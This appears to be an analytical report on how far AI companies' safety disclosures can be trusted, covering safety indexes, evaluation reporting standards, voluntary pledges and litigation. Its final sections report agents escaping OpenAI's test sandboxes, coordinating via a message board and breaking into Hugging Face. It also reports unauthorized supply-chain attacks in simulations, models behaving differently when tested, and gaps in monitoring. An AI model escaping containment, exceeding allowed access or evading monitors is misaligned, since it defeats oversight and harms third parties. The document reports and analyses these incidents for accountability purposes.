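Eight of the nine companies also appear in the 2025 transparency index. The ninth, Z.ai, got a D- (0.88) from the institute's reviewers.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Rank | Transparency index, 2025 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
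| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 6 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 7 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n companies, with D as the sum of the squared differences in rank, the formula is:

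correlation = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

Here D is 18 and n is 8, so the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. Unrelated rankings would match this closely less than 2% of the time, so the agreement is probably not luck. Its strength is very uncertain, though, and a standard approximation gives a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.95. Leaving out a single company can also change the correlation considerably, to 0.93 without DeepSeek or 0.68 without Anthropic.

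Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which lead both rankings. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.2, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a sample that small.

The two indexes also assessed different models. Wan and colleagues scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4. A year later, the institute's reviewers assessed Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark. But the gap in dates doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The previous edition of the institute's index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in the same month as Stanford's and covers seven of the same companies. For those seven, Stanford's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the December grades and 0.75 with the July grades.

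The institute's two editions agree with each other no better, with a correlation between December and July of again 0.79 across the eight companies in both. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, less than the step from a C to a C+, so a small change in grades could easily reorder those five companies.

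Letter grades can make small changes look larger. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Future of Life Institute gives the company a C in its table of results but a C+ in the text, and Axios reported a C.

### Why DeepSeek and xAI change places

DeepSeek ranks three places higher for transparency than for safety because it discloses a lot about engineering. Wan and colleagues gave it 75% of the points for basic information about its model and 44% of the points for computing power, the third-best result among 13 companies. It earned 20% on risks, 20% on safeguards and nothing on monitoring after release. The AI Safety Index does not score the hardware behind a model, and DeepSeek has not published a safety framework. The index's reviewers failed it in four of the six domains.

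xAI is in the opposite position. It earned no points from Stanford for basic information about its model, for risks or for safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could credit it with a published safety framework, which DeepSeek and Mistral lack, and with regularly releasing its system prompts. They still thought its framework weak and gave it a D in that domain, but this was enough to put it ahead of two companies with an F.

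The transparency index correlates most strongly with the institute's grades for current harms (0.91) and least strongly with its grades for safety frameworks (0.71). The correlation with the information-sharing grades is 0.75, but it should be the highest of the six domains if these differences in content were the whole explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places in every domain, so almost any measure on which those three score well will correlate well with all six sets of grades. The three companies may be better at everything, or a reviewer's general opinion of a company may affect every grade. The published averages can't separate these two explanations.

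The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, so their scores are not fully independent. Stanford's index and SaferAI's study are more independent of each other, and their rankings of the six companies they both cover have a correlation of 0.54.

### How much depends on the scorers and their rules

The 89.4% agreement rate that Wan and colleagues reported for their scorers means nearly 11 disagreements per company. It was up from about 85% in the earlier editions, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers were "no". Before the companies replied, the average score was about 31, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The scorers closed about three-quarters of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. (Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa.)

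That is good for work of this kind, but not precise enough to separate companies with similar scores. Meta finished one point behind DeepSeek. Two more points for Meta would have raised the correlation with the AI Safety Index from 0.79 to 0.86.

The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades, which hides disagreement between them. It keeps the individual grades confidential, and its description of the method gives no figure for how closely they agreed. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, they had no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers and almost no information about the companies' policies. Some reviewers thought there was too little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of reported retaliation.

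Stanford's equal weights are also arbitrary. If only the ten indicators on risks and safeguards counted, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic at seven points. Google would have three, despite finishing ahead of OpenAI in the full index. The correlation with the AI Safety Index would fall to 0.68, even though these ten indicators are closest to that index's subject.

Changes in the criteria make it hard to compare a company's scores over time. The institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two on current harms, which cover military work and the response to serious incidents. It also added a reviewer. During the same period, xAI stopped answering the survey and the reports about sexual images appeared, so nobody can tell how much of its fall in the ranking came from worse conduct and how much from changes in the scoring.

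The Future of Life Institute counts answering its survey as an indicator. It publishes the answers, and some of the information became public only because it asked. For example, Google DeepMind and Meta used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies they hadn't published. The five companies that responded also have the five highest overall grades, averaging 1.83 against 0.58 for the rest. Responding raises a grade directly, regardless of how safe the company is, though open companies may well be safer, and companies with good answers have more reason to respond. In the press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency".

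Some indicators also suit American companies better than Chinese ones. On one, companies earn credit for reporting to a voluntary scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies, but according to the grading sheet, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't based in a G7 country. Chinese companies deal more with binding rules and government standards than with public promises. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules for each domain. Nationality can't explain all the low scores, since the French company Mistral came last and xAI, which is American, also failed.

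### Writing to the rubric

Scoring changes what companies publish. Some companies have set up internal processes for writing the reports that Stanford's team requests. New disclosures made up roughly half of AI21 Labs' points in 2024, when it reported its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. It withheld all three the next year, so at least some of this openness didn't last.

Publishing to earn points isn't necessarily bad. To earn the point for disclosing how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, a company would have to measure the overlap. But other points require only the right sentence, and scores on those can rise while becoming less informative. Suppose half of companies are careful, and one checklist item asks whether a company names someone who can halt a release. If 60% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones do so, a company that names someone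 is three times as likely to be careful as careless. Suppose those shares rise to 95% and 90% once companies have seen the checklist. The average score on the item then more than doubles, from 40% to 92.5%, but a company that names someone is only slightly more likely to be careful than careless.

The institute's index includes recommendations for each company, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, and companies can use these to improve their grades. Its reviewers can partly guard against empty compliance by comparing a policy with the company's record. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking against the company.

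Stanford replaced most of its indicators in 2025, which made old answers less useful but also made scores harder to compare with those from earlier years. Companies still saw the new list before they wrote their reports. A better check would keep a few questions secret until the companies had published. If their answers improved on the questions they had seen but not on secret ones about the same subjects, they would probably be tailoring their reports to the rubric.

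### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if different people who apply the same rules get the same result. It is valid if it tracks what readers use it to measure. Two people could agree on the number of pages in every system card, and their count would still be a poor measure of safety. The agreement rate for Stanford's index is evidence of reliability. Wan and colleagues designed the index to measure transparency, and it may do that well without showing which companies are safe.

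To test whether disclosure scores track safety, researchers would need to compare the scores with a separate measure of safety. They would have to choose that measure in advance, score companies' documents on a fixed date, and then wait, perhaps a year, before measuring the outcome. People who didn't know the scores would do the measuring, without relying on the companies' own accounts. They might count serious security breaches or test how often outsiders can get a model to help with a crime. The study would also have to compare companies with similar budgets and similarly capable models. Otherwise, a large safety staff might produce both better documents and safer models, and a reader could predict safety just as well from the company's size.

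There may be too few companies to detect a correlation between disclosure and safety. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With eight companies, the chance is about one in four. Testing dozens of models would help less than it might seem, because models from the same developer share safety staff and often much of their documentation.

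The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), released on December 1, 2026, is one possible outcome measure. It combines five tests of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including a test of whether common tricks can get around the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The index covered 56 models at launch, and the testers didn't need to trust any company's system card.

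It would measure only part of safety, though. Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and left model theft for later. Refusals are also weak evidence of whether a company would delay a dangerous release. The testers ran downloadable models without separate safety filters, to imitate what a determined attacker could do. That is sensible, but it means a comparison of DeepSeek with Anthropic would partly reflect how each company releases its models.

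The 0.91 correlation between Stanford's scores and the institute's current-harms grades is a very crude version of such a study. The transparency scores came first, and the grades depend partly on outside safety tests. But the reviewers knew which companies they were grading, and the current-harms grades also cover military work and watermarking AI-generated content. The correlation was also the highest of six, and the same three companies lead in both the scores and the grades.

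None of the three scoring projects appears to have tested its scores against an independent measure of safety. SaferAI scored only what companies promise, and a study of companies' commitments to the White House relied on public evidence to judge whether companies had kept them. It is unclear whether anyone else has run such a test.

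## Can a reader check the test results in a system card?

In April 2025, OpenAI published results showing that its new o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, later gave the two models a harder version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who relied on OpenAI's figures would have missed an improvement in an ability that could help someone work with a dangerous virus.

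*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI told readers which version of the test it used. Its models had to pick one correct answer from a list, whereas SecureBio recommends making them find every correct answer, though it published that advice only after OpenAI's report. The two models may have tied because both had reached the limit of what the easier version could measure. OpenAI's figures were accurate, but readers needed to know more about the test to interpret them.

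### What a reader needs to know

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 requirements, written after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and nonprofits. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each requirement. A company can keep hazardous details secret without losing points if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

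Most of the requirements concern six kinds of information:

| Information | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The risk | A test of textbook knowledge may show that a model could help a beginner, but not that it could help an expert. |
| A sample task | It shows how hard the test is, and whether the model has to recall facts or plan an experiment. |
| The effort to draw out the ability | A low score may only mean that the model refused to answer, or that the testers gave it too little time or no tools. |
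| Human scores | A score of 60% could be far below an expert's or far above it. |
| Uncertainty | A small gap between two models may be chance. |
| The result that would have changed the decision | Without it, a company can call any score acceptable. |

Human scores can change how worrying a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed progress but not how worrying that progress was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, though, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

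Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to look up facts or reason about them. A test that short is also imprecise. If a model answers 60% of 33 questions correctly, its score on a much longer test of the same kind could plausibly be from 43% to 77%. With 330 questions, the range would be 55% to 65%.

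A few lines can give readers much of what they need. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported that it tested two pre-release versions between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with a filter on biological content turned off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Readers therefore know that the filter didn't lower the scores, and they can compare the model with human experts.

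McCaslin and colleagues use an invented example to show how a company could report the result that would have changed the decision. The company tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more testing. The company can still change its interpretation after seeing the score, but it should disclose the change.

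Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that 16 of the 23 requirements had been at least partly met by at least one report. None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described how testers had elicited the model's abilities, or clearly stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Asking for a sample question is reasonable, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that all three companies belong to, recommends including one, with any dangerous details removed, in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

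### Applying STREAM to a 2026 result

STREAM's first version covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its requirements to suit other fields, such as cybersecurity. Those requirements can be tried on a result from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic states there that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" the older Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's hacking tests, including ExploitBench.

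The tests measure hacking ability, but an amateur who exploits known flaws poses a different danger from a team of experts who look for new ones. Under STREAM, a report should name the kind of attacker the test is meant to address and explain why the test suits that danger.

Without a sample task, a reader can't tell from the name ExploitBench whether the model had to break into a toy program or a well-protected browser. The test is public, so a specialist could look it up, but a report earns credit under STREAM only for what it contains.

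Test scores depend partly on how much effort the testers put into drawing out a model's ability. An older model might score lower than a newer one because it refused more of the tasks, or because the testers gave it less time or fewer tools. A reader needs the settings for both models to rule this out.

*Human scores.* Like Google's comparison of Gemini models, this comparison shows progress over an older model but not how the new model compares with a skilled human hacker.

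The word "substantially" suggests that the lead is more than luck, but a reader needs the scores and the number of tasks to judge whether it is. On a test with 30 tasks, a lead of 70% to 50% could plausibly be due to chance.

A model can beat an older one and still be safe to release, so the comparison doesn't show a reader which score would have led Anthropic to delay the release or strengthen its safeguards. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company's policy has moved from test thresholds that rule a danger in or out toward overall judgments of risk. This may lead to better judgments, since no single test is very reliable, but it gives outsiders less to check.

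Experts can still find weaknesses in what Anthropic publishes. MCNAIR reviewed the chemical and biological ratings in the September card. It noted that the newest automated test it knew of for Anthropic's higher weapons threshold dated from a May card for Claude Opus 4.8. A test may become too easy as models improve.

### Complete reports of weak tests

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company can satisfy STREAM with a badly flawed test, as long as it reports enough for an expert to notice the flaws. The same problem affects a much larger project, described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a public website that gathers results from AI tests of all kinds and flags missing information. It combines descriptions of the tests, the settings and scores from individual runs, and basic facts about the models. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000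 results.

For each result, the software checks who reported it, whether other organizations got a similar score, and whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For each test, it calculates a completeness score, the share of 28 fields that contain information.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. The live site, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, gives 78% for a larger collection. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the settings and developers supplied none.

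The median completeness score of 10.7%, or three filled fields out of 28, probably reflects how many test descriptions the project had gathered more than how well people document their tests. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a detailed description in the collection. Among the tests with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%.

Reuel and colleagues also warn that high scores could be used for "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete report as evidence of a good test. They give no letter grades or pass marks for that reason. A company could fill in every field for a test too crude to detect the ability it is supposed to measure.

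### Reports by developers and by outsiders

Several of the same researchers had already compared what developers and outsiders publish about AI's effects on society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

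Some of this gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies were bound to cover it, while a developer that skipped a subject got a 0. They also scored how much detail a report gave, not whether the evaluation was sound.

The decline in developers' own reporting is harder to explain away. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although they evidently knew how to report it. Someone at a for-profit developer told the researchers that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad".

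Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they depend on the developer to learn how much computing power it used or how it treated the people who labeled its data. Only 8% of developers' reports covered this labor, and outsiders published almost nothing about it. The study left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so it doesn't show whether outsiders report those in more detail too.

### Comparing one company with another

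A customer choosing between models has to compare results from companies that test in different ways. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems. The cards total roughly 476,000 words and would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

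Even a reader with that much time would find few direct comparisons. Companies often run different tests. When two run the same one, they may use different parts of it, give their models different tools or let them reason for longer. A model that scores 80% with web access isn't necessarily better than one that scores 70% without it. Leading models also score close to the maximum on several familiar tests, so small differences mean little. Some important claims aren't scores, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model", which is hard to compare with anything in a competitor's card.

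Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing the material into trading cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* covers 28 models from nine developers. The cards make disclosures much easier to find, but they can't correct for differences in how the developers ran their tests.

Those differences can be large. In the Evaluation Cards collection, Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had measured the same thing. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. GPT-5's reported score on one set of math problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

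Comparing a company's new scores with its old ones is risky too. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in its earlier system cards, because its policies, test data and grading change. It supplied comparison scores for an earlier model so that readers could compare the two models.

### When outsiders run their own tests

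Readers who can't check a company's tests may still be able to compare its conclusions with an outsider's. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

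*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

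These results support OpenAI's rating. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the test can distinguish between models, and a model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 4% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. But the test used only one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching it and that a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

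Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, shows the model's limits more clearly. It reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" tier. Both evaluations found a big improvement, but someone who read only AISI's might think that GPT-6 Astra could break into almost anything.

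OpenAI's rating was also an unusual safety claim, because a company might exaggerate how dangerous its model is to publicize how powerful it is. AISI's results make it less likely that OpenAI did this. They don't show that the public version is safe to use, because AISI turned off the model's safeguards against hacking and so didn't test whether they would stop a criminal.

Outside testing fits OpenAI's account of the model's behavior less well. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for "respecting task boundaries". On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations the model made unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

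The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a model could be better at staying within limits in most work but worse in the situations AISI simulated. OpenAI made its claim in a launch announcement, not a system card. A business deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would still want to know about both accounts. No test fully settles how a model will behave in use, since models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

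Outside results can also come too late to help with a decision. AISI published its network results about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and by then OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2.

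## Do companies act as their disclosures say?

Outsiders can rerun a test of a model, but they can check a promise about a company's behavior only by waiting to see what the company does. The AI Safety Index's reviewers have judged that companies' practices fall short of their public commitments. The largest attempt to measure that gap covers promises that AI companies made to the White House.

### The White House commitments

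In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models in tests, to protect the models from theft and to report on their limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%.

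Companies did worst on securing model weights against theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little evidence in the company's own publications. They didn't use leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that doesn't protect them at all. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. Most of the commitments also didn't require companies to publish anything.

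The scores can also overstate how well a company behaves. A company earned a point for describing a practice, whether or not it followed that practice. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps without deducting points for conduct that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected.

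Eight of the companies received all four points for watermarking even though they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Those four points are worth 13 percentage points, which equals Apple's entire score.

Vague promises made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, because about half of the final scores were positive. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore only about half the maximum possible, compared with three-quarters for the scorers of Stanford's transparency index.

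A perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. To measure the commitments' effect, researchers would need to know what the companies did before signing, or what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment after six months, partly to make changes in behavior visible.

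### Pledges to pause

Halting work on a model costs a company much more than publishing a test result, so a careless company should find it harder to promise. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It sorted those measures into numbered AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not rate a model as less dangerous just because competitors' models posed the same danger, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

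According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed them when competitors had weaker safeguards, but Anthropic continued to describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

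Anthropic removed that description on February 24, 2026. It mainly argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead, Anthropic wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

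Anthropic also said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

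Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

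The AI Safety Index's reviewers found that most of the leading companies, not only Anthropic, had weakened or dropped such pledges. Meta's pledge could already lapse once a competitor's model was equally dangerous, and Google DeepMind had no clear pledge in the first place. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

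OpenAI's framework leaves decisions about pausing to its leaders. In the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face described below, the company suspended a form of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. It presented the pause as time to improve security, not as fulfilling an earlier pledge.

### The value of a pledge that a company can withdraw

A company that can withdraw a pledge before it becomes expensive risks only the anger that follows. Suppose a promise to pause brings a company $30 million a year in extra business, and withdrawing it costs $40 million in lost goodwill. A careless company that withdraws the promise after two and a half years gains $75 million, loses $40 million, and ends up $35 million ahead without ever pausing. It therefore has as much reason to make the promise as a careful company does.

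The figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Anthropic reasoned this way. But its pledge lasted almost exactly that long, and its actions during that time are a better guide to how much readers could learn from the policy.

In 2023 Anthropic described the safeguards it would need for its next level, ASL-3. It activated them in May 2025, and says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A reader who had relied on that part of the policy would have correctly predicted what the company did. However, the company could afford these measures and said they came at "reasonable costs".

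The policy was a less reliable guide to what Anthropic would do about the next level. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but in February 2026 it described its higher levels as "largely undefined". Anthropic had rewritten the scheme in between, so whether it broke the promise depends on whether a new version of the policy cancels the old one. If a new version does, readers can rely on such promises only until the next revision.

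Readers also disagreed about how firm the pledge to pause was. GovAI's two researchers already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they learned little from the change. Many others took the pledge as binding, and the researchers say Anthropic failed to correct them. Some critics described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conclude that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Anthropic did introduce the ASL-3 safeguards, so that conclusion goes too far, but it is reasonable for promises about the distant future that are expensive to keep.

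GovAI compares three options for Anthropic and prefers that it drop the pledge and explain why. Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed this would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could also have kept the pledge and used the exception for competitors, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk.

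Dropping the pledge also removes a reason to hide bad news. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Anthropic can now publish a high estimate of risk and continue, which may make its disclosures more candid but also gives them less effect. GovAI worries that a report describing a risk as unacceptable while still justifying a release will cause less alarm than a pause would have.

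Revising a policy openly helps readers only if they can see what changed. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, with marked-up comparisons for many of them, but its list shows none for version 3.0, the version with the biggest change. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 8, 2026, so anyone relying on the policy had to check it again about once a month.

### The attack on Hugging Face

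In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, which means they carried out long tasks on their own. They ran inside sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on difficult tasks got onto the internet. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company had no reason to publish a system card for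 it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair business practices and public nuisance. In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore violating California's SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. Bonta's case rests partly on assurances OpenAI gave the public before the attack. The table compares them with the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and with OpenAI's own account.

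| Subject | OpenAI's earlier assurances | The state's allegation | OpenAI's account in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments | It had a secure research environment, according to Wang and colleagues. The state says it also described its sandboxes as strong enough to stop models from breaking out. | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous. | It had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. |
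| Monitoring | The state says it promised robust monitoring and constant oversight. | It ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. | Its monitors covered many training runs but not these tests. One team saw unapproved internet access in late May. |
| Safeguards | The state says it promised appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It deliberately removed protections during experiments. | It used fewer safeguards than in its public products so that it could measure what the models could do. |

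Most of the assurances in the table are the state's paraphrases, and the exact wording matters because a statement like "We monitor our models" could be true of most of OpenAI's work and still mislead a reader about the riskiest tests. OpenAI already had systems for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

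OpenAI has reported the escape, the missing monitors and the early warning signs, so these facts don't depend on the lawsuit. Those reports don't establish what the company knew when it gave its assurances, and the state still has to prove that the assurances were misleading. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The California Attorney General argues that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and so kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

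The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had found the activity internally. The state says that, by the company's own account, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face published a post about the attack.

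According to OpenAI's later timeline, Hugging Face published on July 16, OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two on July 20. OpenAI's team may well have found the activity itself, but only after the attack was over and public. This timeline is much less reassuring than the July statement, which also left out the signs that staff had seen in May.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. These figures don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents, which makes the company's July statement hard to check.

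OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also called the company's response "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the models' behavior.

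Some evidence suggests that OpenAI isn't alone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits in a separate lawsuit against five developers, cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

If the state wins, the cost to OpenAI will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which wouldn't discourage a company of OpenAI's size from making a misleading claim. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, which could cost far more.

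### How much one incident can show

A single escape disproves a claim that models can't get out of a sandbox, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI's other assurances are false, let alone those of other companies.

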